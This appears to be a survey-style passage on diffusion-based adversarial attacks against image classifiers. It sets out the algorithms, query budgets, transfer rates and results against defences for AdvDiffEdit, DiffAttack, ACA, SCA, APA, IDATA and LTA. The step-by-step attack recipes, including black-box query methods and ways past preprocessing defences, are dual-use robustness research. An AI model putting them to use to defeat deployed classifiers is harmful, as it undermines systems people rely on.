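AdvDiffEdit, the attack in Wang and Cullina's CVPR workshop paper *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026), searches for a random noise pattern that leads the generator to redraw the photograph in a way that misleads the classifier, rather than altering the image at each denoising step. The attack needs only one bit of feedback per query, whether the classifier's top answer is still correct.

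1. Encode the photograph and add random noise, at first 30% of the way to full noise.
2. Estimate the clean picture with one noise prediction and ask the classifier about it. Try up to 50 noise patterns.
3. If one of them fools the classifier, make small random changes to the noise and keep those that bring the picture closer to the original without losing the error.
4. Denoise fully and query again. If the picture still fools the classifier, stop.
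5. If denoising has undone the error, repeat on the new picture with less noise. If no pattern worked in step 2, try again with more noise.

The one-step estimate makes the search affordable, because otherwise each of the 50 trials would require a full denoising run.

With roughly 1,000 queries per photograph, AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The altered photographs also fooled three unseen classifiers 59.5% of the time. Boundary Attack, an older method that uses the same kind of feedback but changes pixels, made 20,000 queries, and its images fooled those three classifiers only 8.2% of the time, which is about how often they misclassify untouched photographs.

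The edits are large, however. When Wang and Cullina capped the noise at 30%, the attack succeeded only 5.4% of the time. The success rate rose to 30.7% at a cap of 40%, 72.4% at 50% and 93.7% at 60%. DiffAttack noises the image only a quarter of the way. At 60%, the generator redraws much of the fox, and the classifier's one-bit answer doesn't show whether it is still a red fox. Some of the successes may also be ordinary generator errors, since a few of the dozens of random redrawings searched would be misclassified anyway. A control that kept the first redrawing at each noise level would show how often this happens.

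### Attacking with probabilities

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, published in November) makes smaller edits but requires more feedback, because the target must return its probabilities as well as its answer. ("Score-based" refers to these outputs, not to ScoreAdv.) The attack uses DiffAttack's set-up, including the five inversion steps and the null-text tuning. It perturbs the inverted latent and then the result of each denoising step, which makes six rounds of queries. It uses at most 360 queries per picture with 60 per round, or 720 with 120 per round.

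The queries replace the gradient with an estimate. Let $S(x)$ be the log-probability of the strongest wrong label. The most effective of the six versions, Latent-ZOsignSGD, tries $q$ random directions $u_k$ and computes

$$\hat g=\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{q\,\eta}\,u_k ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step. If a direction raises the wrong label's probability it counts in favour, and if it lowers the probability it counts against. The latent then moves by the signs of $\hat g$, and no value may move by more than 0.1 per round. The queries use the partly denoised latent as it stands, without a clean-image estimate. This works because only the last quarter of the noise is left by then.

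Yuhang Chen and colleagues attacked eleven ordinary classifiers one at a time. Average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 21.3% with 360 queries and to 12.1% with 720, while FID rose only from 57.8 to 59.6. The strongest transfer attack in their comparison, the full-gradient version of APA, reduced accuracy to 17.7% without querying the target, with an FID of 72.0. Changing many latent values at once was essential, since SimBA, a version that tries one value at a time, left accuracy at 70.8% after 720 queries.

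They also tested two ways to use the generator's prompt to help the attack. One adds guidance towards the current runner-up label, such as "kit fox", and takes one extra query per step. With strong guidance and 120 queries per round, it cut average accuracy to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4, and pushing the generator towards a kit fox risks making the true label wrong. The other searches for a small change to the prompt embedding, which takes 61 extra queries per step. Latent-ZOsignSGD did better when it used those queries on the latent instead. Accuracy was 15.4% with about 665 queries split between the embedding and the latent, compared with 12.1% with 720 queries on the latent alone.

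In an ablation on ResNet-50, accuracy was 85.2% with runner-up guidance and no latent change, 67.9% with the prompt search, and 20.8% with the latent attack alone. As in DiffAttack, changing the latent accounts for most of the drop in accuracy.

The table compares attacks on ResNet-50 by the feedback they need. Both Latent-HSJA rows come from one November paper, which adapted an older label-only attack to the inverted latent.

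| Attack | Feedback per query | Queries per picture | ResNet-50 errors |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Boundary Attack (pixels) | right or wrong | 20,000 | 93.0% |
| AdvDiffEdit | right or wrong | about 1,000 | 96.8% |
| Latent-HSJA | predicted label | 360 | 62.1% |
| Latent-HSJA | predicted label | 7,200 | 54.8% |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | probabilities | 360 | 79.2% |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | probabilities | 720 | 89.7% |

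Latent-HSJA gets worse with more queries because it uses them to move the picture closer to the original, right up to the classifier's decision boundary. Saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds the colour values, which restores the correct answer for many pictures.

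## How do later attacks limit unwanted changes and computing cost?

With ACA and DiffAttack, a small change to a deeply inverted latent can alter the whole image, and computing an exact gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory and time. Later attacks keep the image closer to the original photograph mainly by fitting the generator, or the noise it uses, to that photograph. To save memory, they estimate gradients, or recalculate intermediate results instead of storing them.

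### Where the time and memory go

Zihao Pan and colleagues list the following times for an A100 graphics card, with MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Seconds per picture |
|---|---:|
| ADef | 0.41 |
| tAdv | 4.88 |
| ACE | 6.64 |
| SAE | 8.80 |
| SCA | 9.85 |
| NCF | 10.45 |
| ColorFool | 12.18 |
| cAdv | 18.67 |
| ACA | 125.33 |

ACA takes 12 times as long as NCF and 14 times as long as SAE. Null-text tuning, rather than the attack itself, probably takes up much of that time, since ACA's maximum of 500 tuning updates would take about two minutes at the speed Mokady and colleagues reported.

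Memory is the tighter limit. DiffAttack's memory use grows by roughly 2 GB with each extra denoising step. At that rate, computing an exact gradient through ACA's 50 steps would take about 100 GB, more than the 80 GB on the largest A100, and ACA's larger images would add to that.

DiffAttack limits computation by inverting only five steps, which Jianqi Chen and colleagues describe as a trade-off between distortion and room to attack. SCA, APA and IDATA all invert further than DiffAttack, and each limits unwanted changes or memory use in a different way.

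### SCA stores noise that rebuilds the photograph

SCA uses a sampler that adds noise at every step, as the original diffusion procedure did. SCA computes this noise in advance so that the steps reproduce the photograph.

1. Ask LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images, for a detailed caption.
2. Make a noisy version of the photograph's latent for each of the 10 to 20 time steps, drawing the noise independently each time.
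3. For each step, calculate the noise that would take the sampler from one noisy version exactly to the next, less noisy one. Store this as a noise map.
4. Change the noisiest latent by at most 0.1 per value, and denoise it with the stored noise maps.
5. Estimate how the latent should change to raise the classifier's error, and update it. Do this ten times.

Write $\mu_t$ for the latent that the sampler predicts before it adds noise, and $\sigma_t$ for the noise scale. The noise map $n_t$ and the step that uses it are

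$$n_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad z_{t-1}=\mu_t+\sigma_t n_t .$$

Suppose the sampler predicts 0.50 for one value, the prepared latent holds 0.62, and $\sigma_t$ is 0.2. The noise map stores $(0.62-0.50)/0.2=0.6$, and adding $0.2\times0.6$ to the prediction during denoising gives 0.62 again. The reconstruction is therefore exact apart from what the autoencoder loses. SCA needs no null-text tuning, which probably accounts for much of its speed. It also uses DPM-Solver++, a sampler that needs fewer steps.

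The stored noise also weakens the attack's influence on the picture. In the simplified case from the discussion of ACA's skip gradient, where latent values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a change to ACA's starting latent reaches the finished latent at full strength. In the same case, the basic form of SCA's sampler multiplies the change by $\sqrt{\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}}$ at each step. The product over all steps is about $\sqrt{\alpha_T}$, or 0.07, so a change of 0.1 would shrink to 0.007. Changes to real latents carry through more strongly because neighbouring values are related, but SCA should still pass on less of a change than ACA.

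SCA's images stay much closer to the originals than ACA's do. Zihao Pan and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.136 for SCA and 0.597 for ACA. Their PSNR values are 20.6 dB for SCA and 11.0 dB for ACA, which correspond to typical pixel changes of about 24 and 72 levels out of 255. Other papers report an LPIPS closer to 0.37 for ACA, so the true gap may be smaller. SCA transfers about as well as ACA when both averages exclude the surrogate.

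The role of the caption is less clear. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a photograph of a coffee cup drifted from the original when the attack used a short caption from BLIP-2, and stayed closer to it with a long one from LLaVA-NeXT. But with no caption, the picture hardly changed and the attack failed. They suggest that the constraints were too strong in that case, which is odd if the caption restrains the picture. The caption may instead amplify the attack's changes, with a detailed one steering them so that they do less harm to the picture.

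To avoid backpropagating through the denoising in step 5, SCA adds $N$ small random changes to the latent, generates a picture for each, and measures how well each change in the picture agrees with the classifier's gradient. Every update therefore takes $N+1$ full generations.

This estimate beat the skip gradient by a wide margin in the ViT-B test described earlier. A third version, which made no allowance for denoising, fooled ViT-B on only 12.3% of the photographs, and ViT-B misclassifies 8.9% of them even when they are unaltered. The third version should have performed like the skip gradient, whose only allowance for denoising is a constant that doesn't affect the updates, so it must have left out something more.

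### APA first trains the generator on the photograph

Jiang and colleagues adapt the generator instead of the noise. Before the attack, APA briefly trains the generator on the single photograph so that an altered latent still produces a similar image. The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 320 by 320 matrix and a rank of 4, the correction has 2,560 trainable numbers, compared with 102,400 in the full matrix.

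The first stage is ordinary diffusion training with a single picture. APA adds noise $\epsilon$ to the fox's latent at a random time step and adjusts the correction $\Delta\theta$ so that the network predicts that noise better:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\;\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(z_t,t,C)\|_2^2 .$$

The second stage is the attack.

1. Invert the photograph all the way to $z_T$.
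2. Denoise it. In the last ten steps, estimate the finished latent, blend the estimate with the photograph's own latent, and show the decoded result to the surrogate. Shift the noise prediction in the direction that raises the surrogate's error.
3. Average each of these estimated pictures with the final picture, then pad, resize or brighten the result at random.
4. Average the surrogate's gradients over these pictures and update $z_T$ with momentum.
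5. Repeat until $z_T$ has had ten updates.

The blend in step 2 compensates for the poor early estimates that affect other step-wise attacks. It weights the photograph's latent by the noise weight, $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, so the classifier's input is 87% original when the noise weight is 0.87 and 30% original when it is 0.3.

APA lets each value of $z_T$ change by up to 0.4, four times ACA's limit. It makes ten updates of 0.04, which can't add up to more than 0.4, so the limit has no effect. APA with the skip gradient still changes images less than ACA does, with an LPIPS of 0.25 compared with 0.37 in the same test.

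To test the two-stage design, Jiang and colleagues removed the LoRA stage and instead penalized distance from the original latent during the attack. A stronger penalty kept the images more similar to the originals but weakened the attack. The two-stage version achieved a better combination of similarity and transfer.

Their other ablations keep the LoRA stage and use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Version of the attack | Success on surrogate | Success on unseen classifiers |
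|---|---:|---:|
| Latent, skip gradient | 96.8% | 48.3% |
| With guidance at each step | 99.7% | 54.9% |
| With augmented pictures instead | 92.1% | 62.4% |
| With both | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Latent, exact gradient | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| Prompt embedding, exact gradient | 99.5% | 62.1% |

Step-wise guidance adds 6.6 points of transfer and augmentation adds 14.1, but together they add 27, so each seems to make the other more effective. The method in the first row resembles ACA with a LoRA stage and a looser limit, but it transfers less well than ACA, which reached 59.5%. Tying the generator to the photograph apparently reduces transfer, though the later additions more than make up for the loss.

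Changing the prompt embedding works almost as well as changing the latent on the surrogate model, but is 26 points less successful when transferred to other models. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the prompt's indirect effect on the image. In DiffAttack's comparison, changing the text also did worse than changing the latent, though the text version had the added aim of producing a particular wrong label.

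The prompt version transfers less well than the latent version but changes the image less, with an LPIPS of 0.09 compared with 0.23. It also transfers slightly better than ACA, with about a quarter of ACA's LPIPS, so attacking the prompt does not necessarily lead to poor transfer. The latent version may transfer better partly because it changes the image more. Comparing the two versions at equal LPIPS would show how much this matters.

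### Exact and skipped gradients

APA computes its exact gradient with checkpointing, which recalculates intermediate results. This takes time, so Jiang and colleagues cut the denoising from 50 steps to 10.

The exact gradient improved average transfer with all four surrogates, by between 8.6 points (ViT-B) and 14.9 points (MobileNet-v2). It did not change the pictures more, with an LPIPS of 0.23 compared with 0.25 for the skipped gradient. It also helped against eleven of the twelve defences tested. The exception was a ViT-B trained on adversarial examples, which the attack fooled 42.1% of the time with the exact gradient and 45.6% with the skipped gradient.

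The gradient may not have caused the whole improvement, because the two versions also differ in the number of denoising steps and the share of those steps that is guided. APA guides the last ten steps, which is the entire process in the exact version but only the last fifth in the skip version. Jiang and colleagues found that guiding more steps strengthens the attack, so wider guidance could account for part of the gain. Running the skip gradient with 10 steps would show whether it does.

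### IDATA makes denoising reversible

IDATA, an attack by Yi Pan and colleagues, saves memory by recovering earlier latents from later ones during the backward calculation, so it never has to store the whole chain.

Because one can't undo an ordinary DDIM step exactly, IDATA adapts a solution from EDICT, an image-editing method, and denoises two copies of the latent in turn. Call the copies $p$ and $q$, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the fixed coefficients of a DDIM step. Then

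$$p'=a_t\,p+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(q),\qquad q'=a_t\,q+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(p').$$

Each copy changes by an amount that depends only on the other copy, so one can solve for the old values in reverse order:

$$q=\frac{q'-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(p')}{a_t},\qquad p=\frac{p'-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(q)}{a_t}.$$

For example, let $a_t=1$ and $b_t=-0.1$, and let a function that squares its input stand in for the network. If both copies start at 2, then $p'=2-0.1\times4=1.6$ and $q'=2-0.1\times2.56=1.744$. Reversing the steps gives $q=1.744+0.256=2$ and then $p=1.6+0.4=2$. This recovers both starting values exactly, even though squaring is not reversible ($-2$ and 2 have the same square).

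After each step, IDATA also blends the two copies slightly to keep them from drifting apart. This blending is just as easy to undo. The full attack has five parts.

1. Encode the photograph twice and take both copies through 20 of 50 noising steps.
2. Add a learnable change to the low-frequency part of the latents.
3. Denoise both copies and decode them.
4. Compute the surrogate's error on both pictures, plus a penalty on their LPIPS.
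5. Work backwards one step at a time, recovering the latents and recomputing the network's internal results for that step alone. Update the change, and repeat steps 2 to 5 until it has had 20 updates.

In Yi Pan and colleagues' ablation, reversibility cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 GB and left the average success rate almost unchanged, at 67.3% compared with 67.1%. With reversibility, computing the exact gradient no longer takes more memory as the inversion gets deeper.

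Checkpointing could probably have saved nearly as much memory as reversibility does in IDATA. A latent for a 224 by 224 picture has 3,136 numbers and takes up about 13 kilobytes, so storing one for each of 20 steps takes about a quarter of a megabyte. The network's intermediate results are what take up gigabytes, and checkpointing can recompute those too. IDATA's ablation compares reversibility with storing everything, which makes the saving look more specific to reversibility than it is.

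IDATA also needs a lot of computation. It makes 20 updates, each through 20 steps with two noise predictions per step, for a total of 800 predictions before any recalculation. DiffAttack makes 30 updates through five guided steps, also with two predictions per step, for a total of 300. IDATA may well be slower than DiffAttack, but Pan and colleagues report memory use and not running time.

### Limiting the change to low frequencies

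IDATA restricts its changes with a Haar wavelet transform, which splits the latent into two-by-two blocks of values. For each block, the transform computes one sum (the low-frequency part) and three differences (the high-frequency part). The attack changes only the sums. With the usual scaling, adding 0.2 to a block's sum adds 0.1 to each of its four values. The attack can therefore darken a patch of snow, but it can't push values within a block in opposite directions, a change that might show up as fine texture.

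| Version of IDATA | Average success | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither component | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| Low frequencies only | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| Reversible denoising only | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| Both | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

Yi Pan and colleagues argue that low-frequency changes transfer better because different classifiers rely on the same broad structures, but their ablation doesn't support this. Restricting changes to low frequencies made the pictures more faithful but lowered success by more than two points, with or without reversible denoising. Low frequencies might still be the better choice for a given amount of visible change. One could test this by weakening the unrestricted version until its LPIPS matched the restricted version's 0.138, then comparing their success rates.

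IDATA's fidelity scores also need careful interpretation, because the attack minimises LPIPS directly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its LPIPS is 0.133, barely below DiffAttack's 0.137, even though DiffAttack doesn't optimise that measure. IDATA's achievement is reaching this level at a greater depth. Pan and colleagues chose 20 steps because going to 24 pushed LPIPS over their limit of 0.14, so fidelity rather than memory limited the attack's depth at that point.

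### Latent Transfer Attack leaves out denoising

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, dispense with the noise predictor and attack the autoencoder's clean latent directly. With $\mathcal D$ for the decoder and $r$ for a random transformation of the picture, their method, LTA, minimises

$$-\mathbb E_r\big[J(f(r(\mathcal D(z))),y)\big]+\frac{10}{n}\sum_i\max\big(0,\,|\mathcal D(z)_i-x_i|-\varepsilon\big).$$

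The first term rewards errors by the surrogate on randomly resized and cropped versions of the picture. Shaar and colleagues include these transformations because the decoder produces 256 by 256 pictures and classifiers usually expect 224 by 224. The second term, averaged over $n$ colour values, penalises changes of more than 16 levels. LTA makes 150 updates, and after every tenth update it slightly blurs the change to the latent to remove small artefacts.

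The limit on pixel changes is weak. Images within it would have a PSNR of at least 24 dB, but LTA's average is 22.3 dB, so some exceed the limit. Varying the limit from 4 to 32 levels hardly affected the success rate. The ablation with ResNet-50 shows that blurring restrains the attack much more. The success rates below are averages over nine classifiers, including the surrogate.

| Version of LTA | Average success | LPIPS | FID |
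|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autoencoder alone, no attack | 10.2% | 0.118 | 34.6 |
| Latent changed | 96.8% | 0.369 | 122.1 |
| Random transformations added | 98.1% | 0.387 | 129.9 |
| Blurring added instead | 82.0% | 0.204 | 85.0 |
| Full method | 89.9% | 0.235 | 96.9 |

Changing the latent alone achieves a very high attack success rate, and the random transformations add little. Blurring lowers the success rate somewhat but keeps the image closer to the original.

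LTA took 38.1 seconds per picture on a V100 graphics card, and DiffAttack took 68.4. LTA also makes five times as many updates, so its speed advantage per update is even greater. GI-FGSM, a pixel attack, took 0.5 seconds in the same test. DiffAttack's own paper reports 29.9 seconds on an RTX 3090, less than half its time in that test, so timings from different papers are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

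### How much does denoising contribute?

LTA's results imply that latent attacks can transfer very well without denoising. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled the other classifiers 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.9% for DiffAttack. Jianqi Chen and colleagues credited denoising with removing fine noise and leaving broad, recognisable changes, but the decoder can evidently produce such changes by itself. In a frequency analysis of 100 pictures, Shaar and colleagues found that LTA's changes were more concentrated in low frequencies than those of any other attack they tested.

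The comparison is weaker evidence of what denoising adds, because LTA alters the pictures much more than DiffAttack does. Its LPIPS is 0.235, compared with 0.124 for DiffAttack, and its FID is 97, compared with 49. LTA also uses ten times DiffAttack's learning rate and has no equivalent of its self-attention term. LTA's attacks may transfer better largely because of these bigger changes, and DiffAttack's better pictures may result as much from its other restraints as from denoising.

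Encoding and decoding a photograph with the autoencoder, without any attack, gives an LPIPS of 0.118 in LTA's test, close to DiffAttack's 0.124. Most of DiffAttack's LPIPS could therefore be reconstruction error. This would also explain why it roughly halved when DiffAttack's mask restored the original pixels outside the object.

A cleaner experiment would use one loss and one autoencoder, attack the latent with zero, five and twenty denoising steps, and stop each version at the same LPIPS. If the versions then transferred equally well, the autoencoder would explain most of the transferability, and the extra time and memory for denoising would be hard to justify.

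## Which attacks fool unseen and defended classifiers?

Diffusion-based attacks fool unseen classifiers more often than colour, texture and shape attacks in almost every published test on ImageNet photographs, and most of the defences in those tests reduce their success only slightly. Their lead over good pixel attacks is much smaller, and sometimes the pixel attacks do better. DiffAttack and ACA perform roughly equally well, but comparing them takes some arithmetic because the two papers measure success differently and use different target classifiers.

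### Putting DiffAttack and ACA on one scale

Jianqi Chen and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after DiffAttack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues report the share of images that a classifier gets wrong after ACA, including those it already got wrong. Either score converts to a relative loss of accuracy. If $C$ is the accuracy on untouched photographs and $A$ the accuracy after the attack,

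$$\text{relative loss}=\frac{C-A}{C}.$$

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack lowers the average accuracy of the ten other classifiers in its test from 89.0% to 39.2%, a relative loss of 56.0%. In the ACA test, the accuracy of the nine other classifiers falls from 93.2% to 40.5%, a relative loss of 56.5%. Both papers also tested NCF, a colour attack that takes its colours from real scenes.

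| Attack and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative loss | Relative loss, four shared classifiers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffAttack, in its own paper | 89.0% | 39.2% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| NCF, in the DiffAttack paper | 89.0% | 57.8% | 35.1% | 36.9% |
| ACA, in its own paper | 93.2% | 40.5% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| NCF, in the ACA paper | 93.2% | 58.1% | 37.7% | 35.6% |

The conversion assumes that an attack never accidentally corrects a classifier's mistake. If it does, the relative loss understates the share of images the attack fooled. The classifiers in the DiffAttack test misclassify 11% of the photographs before the attack. If the attack corrected a third of those errors, it would have fooled 60% of the images that the classifiers had initially labelled correctly. The same share of accidental corrections would raise ACA's figure to 59%. A half-point gap between the two attacks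 therefore doesn't show which is stronger.

The choice of target classifiers matters more. DiffAttack's ten include two MLP-Mixers, while ACA's nine include ResNet-152, a deeper version of the surrogate. Only MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT-B and Swin-B appear in both lists, and on those four DiffAttack leads by about 3 points. Even these four are not quite the same targets in both papers. Inception-v3 classifies 80.5% of the untouched photographs correctly in the DiffAttack paper and 95.2% in the ACA paper, probably because Jianqi Chen and colleagues shrink DiffAttack's pictures from 299 to 224 pixels a side. NCF scores similarly in both tests, which suggests that they are about equally hard for a colour attack, but they may not be for a diffusion attack.

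### Pixel attacks that keep up with DiffAttack

The pixel attacks in the DiffAttack paper can change each colour value by up to 16 levels. The two strongest were usually PI-FGSM, which spreads its changes over patches of neighbouring pixels, and S²I-FGSM, which averages gradients over copies of the picture with randomly altered frequencies. The table shows the accuracy of the ten unseen classifiers under each attack.

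| Surrogate | Best pixel attack | Accuracy left by it | NCF | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | S²I-FGSM | 40.9% | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| VGG-19 | S²I-FGSM | 49.0% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | MI-FGSM | 49.9% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| Inception-v3 | PI-FGSM | 58.4% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| ConvNeXt | S²I-FGSM | 20.5% | 53.5% | 22.2% |
| Swin-B | PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 56.3% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B | S²I-FGSM | 32.4% | 54.1% | 32.2% |
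| DeiT-B | S²I-FGSM | 25.7% | 56.7% | 31.2% |
| Mixer-B | PI-FGSM | 47.3% | 62.5% | 46.8% |

DiffAttack beats NCF with all nine surrogates. It beats the best pixel attack with six of them, but its lead exceeds 2 points only with VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2. With Inception-v3, it trails the best pixel attack by 7 points and barely improves on NCF.

The pixel attacks are strong, but they degrade image quality. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PI-FGSM's images have an FID of 92.5, compared with 62.3 for DiffAttack and 57.8 for the untouched photographs. Jianqi Chen and colleagues make this fair point in DiffAttack's defence, but it concerns appearance. An attacker who doesn't mind some speckle would do better with PI-FGSM on that surrogate.

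Combining pixel attacks makes them even stronger. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM alone leaves accuracy at 49.0%. Adding momentum lowers this to 31.4%, and randomly resizing and padding the image at each step lowers it to 26.2%, well below DiffAttack's 38.2%. Two further additions don't help. DiffAttack matches the strongest combination only without its structural controls, with a similar worsening of FID.

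DiffAttack and the other attacks tested in the paper all transferred poorly when the goal was a particular wrong label chosen in advance.

### Fooling the surrogate is a different skill

A high success rate on the surrogate is weak evidence of transfer. In the ACA paper, ACE fooled ResNet-50, the network it was built on, 99.1% of the time, but fooled the nine unseen classifiers only 14.6% of the time. ACA fooled ResNet-50 88.3% of the time and the unseen classifiers 59.5% of the time. DiffAttack also falls short of the 100% that most pixel attacks reach on their own surrogate, and Jianqi Chen and colleagues note that other unrestricted attacks do too. An attacker who has the target's weights does not get a higher success rate by using ACA.

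ACA's lead over NCF comes almost entirely from classifiers unlike the surrogate. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, NCF fools MobileNet-v2 slightly more often than ACA does (71.2% against 69.3%) and ResNet-152 nearly as often (60.5% against 61.7%). But ACA fools Swin-B, a transformer, 51.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for NCF. The gap is almost as wide on PVT-v2, another transformer.

### Birds and cars

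Colour attacks do much better on birds. Jianqi Chen and colleagues repeated their test on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, using each of three classifiers in turn as the surrogate. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 78%. The table gives the average on the two classifiers that the attacker did not use.

| Surrogate | PI-FGSM | NCF | DiffAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 30.7% | 18.3% | 18.0% |
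| SENet154 | 31.8% | 15.5% | 52.6% |
| SE-ResNet101 | 25.8% | 14.8% | 25.3% |

The likely reason is that plumage colour distinguishes many species, so recolouring a bird removes evidence that every classifier uses. It may also remove the evidence a birdwatcher uses, in which case some of NCF's successes are not classifier errors. On photographs of cars, where paint colour does not indicate the model, classifiers kept 40% to 42% accuracy under NCF and 14% to 35% under DiffAttack.

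Yi Pan and colleagues later used both collections to test IDATA, the attack with reversible denoising, and report that it transfers best overall. They didn't include NCF, but their classifiers' error rates on untouched pictures match those in the DiffAttack paper exactly, so the two papers' results should be comparable. For images built on SENet154, IDATA fooled the other two bird classifiers 69.9% of the time, while NCF fooled them 84.5% of the time, leaving 15.5% accuracy. NCF is also slightly ahead with SE-ResNet101 as the surrogate, and IDATA is slightly ahead with ResNet-50.

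### Several attacks in one test

The SCA and APA papers use the same classifiers and photographs as the ACA paper, so their results can be compared without the problem of different targets. Both also list results for ACA and the colour attacks that match the ACA paper's to the decimal. These figures were almost certainly copied, so the agreement doesn't count as replication.

The table gives success rates on the nine classifiers other than the surrogate. Zihao Pan and colleagues report averages for SCA that are 3 to 4 points higher than the table's because they include the surrogate, but their averages for ACA exclude it. Jiang and colleagues added momentum to Diff-PGD, the pixel attack that passes its images through a diffusion model, to make it comparable with ACA.

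| Surrogate | NCF | Diff-PGD with momentum | ACA | SCA | APA, skip gradient | APA, exact gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileViT-s | 40.9% | 40.9% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.3% | 50.0% | 54.4% | 54.5% | 72.1% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.9% | 57.5% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| ViT-B | 35.4% | 44.1% | 58.7% | 58.7% | 66.2% | 74.8% |

SCA and ACA tie, and both versions of APA are clearly ahead on average. But the skip-gradient version fools Swin-B less often than ACA does when the attacker builds the images on any of three surrogates: ResNet-50 (45.7% versus 51.9%), MobileNet-v2 and MobileViT-s. The exact-gradient version beats ACA on Swin-B with every surrogate.

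Diff-PGD behaves more like a pixel attack than like ACA. Its images made using ResNet-50 fool the closely related ResNet-152 78.9% of the time, compared with 61.7% for ACA, but they fool ViT-B only 30.3% of the time, compared with 52.9% for ACA.

None of these tests includes DiffAttack. Yi Pan and colleagues compared it with ACA and two colour attacks on eleven classifiers, using four surrogates. The averages below cover the ten unseen classifiers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they are lower than the averages printed in the paper, which include the surrogate despite their label. Unaltered photographs would score 10% or 11%.

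| Surrogate | ReColorAdv | cAdv | DiffAttack | ACA | VENOM | IDATA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 39.4% | 40.9% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 55.6% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 24.6% | 20.8% | 34.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 61.2% | 64.2% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 31.3% | 27.3% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 52.1% | 56.6% |

The diffusion attacks again beat the colour attacks with every surrogate, but the differences among them are small. IDATA leads ACA by 1 to 2 points, and ACA leads DiffAttack with three of the four surrogates.

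### Is the order stable?

Diffusion-based attacks seem to beat colour attacks reliably on ImageNet photographs, but the size of their lead depends on who ran the test. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ReColorAdv fools MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT-B and Swin-B 22.5% of the time on average in the ACA paper and 42.9% in Yi Pan and colleagues' test. The four classifiers' average error rate on untouched photographs differs by only about 3 points between the two papers, so the two groups probably ran ReColorAdv differently. ACA's average on the same four rises much less, from 58.9% to 63.2%. DiffAttack averages 63.4% in Yi Pan and colleagues' test, too close to ACA to show which transfers better.

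The IDATA paper's transfer rates for DiffAttack, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, equal 100% minus the accuracies in the DiffAttack paper for all ten classifiers, so the IDATA paper probably took them from there. If so, they don't independently confirm how well DiffAttack transfers from ResNet-50.

Papers can even disagree about whether a pixel attack beats a diffusion attack. With images made on Inception-v3, PI-FGSM beats DiffAttack by 7 points in the DiffAttack paper and loses by 2 in the IDATA paper. Its success rates on ConvNeXt, ViT-B, DeiT-B and Mixer-B are identical in the two papers, but on VGG-19 one reports 77.6% and the other 42.6%. At least one of those numbers is probably a mistake, or the rows mix old results with new ones. VENOM's results are also strange, because its images made on ResNet-50 fool the transformer ViT-B 68.5% of the time and VGG-19 only 42.6%. An attack built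 on a convolutional network would normally do better on VGG-19, which is also convolutional.

In each of these papers, the researchers who proposed the winning attack also ran the baselines or copied their results. They had more reason to tune their own method than to tune its rivals, though that doesn't make their results wrong. A lead of one or two points in these tables is too small to rank one attack above another.

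### What preprocessing and debiasing achieve

Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues made adversarial images using ViT-B and tested them against eleven defences. Six clean up the input before classification, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, random resizing and padding, and DiffPure, which purifies the image with a diffusion model. Three are classifiers trained on adversarial images, and two are versions of ResNet-50 trained to depend less on texture.

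Against defended classifiers, ACA's average success rate was 58.1%, compared with 31.2% for NCF and 6.8% for untouched photographs. Relative to accuracy on the untouched photographs, ACA reduced accuracy by 55% and NCF by 26%. ACA's images made using ViT-B had a 58.7% success rate against ordinary classifiers, so the defences as a group made almost no difference to it. NCF did slightly worse than the 35.4% it reached against ordinary classifiers.

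Surprisingly, Shape-ResNet resisted colour changes no better than an ordinary ResNet-50, even though it was trained on pictures with scrambled textures so that it would recognise objects by their outline. SAE, which shifts every hue by the same amount, fooled ResNet-50 49.7% of the time and Shape-ResNet 49.6%. ACA fooled them 60.2% and 60.8% of the time. SAE fooled the other debiased network only 35.1% of the time, but ACA still fooled it 55.6% of the time.

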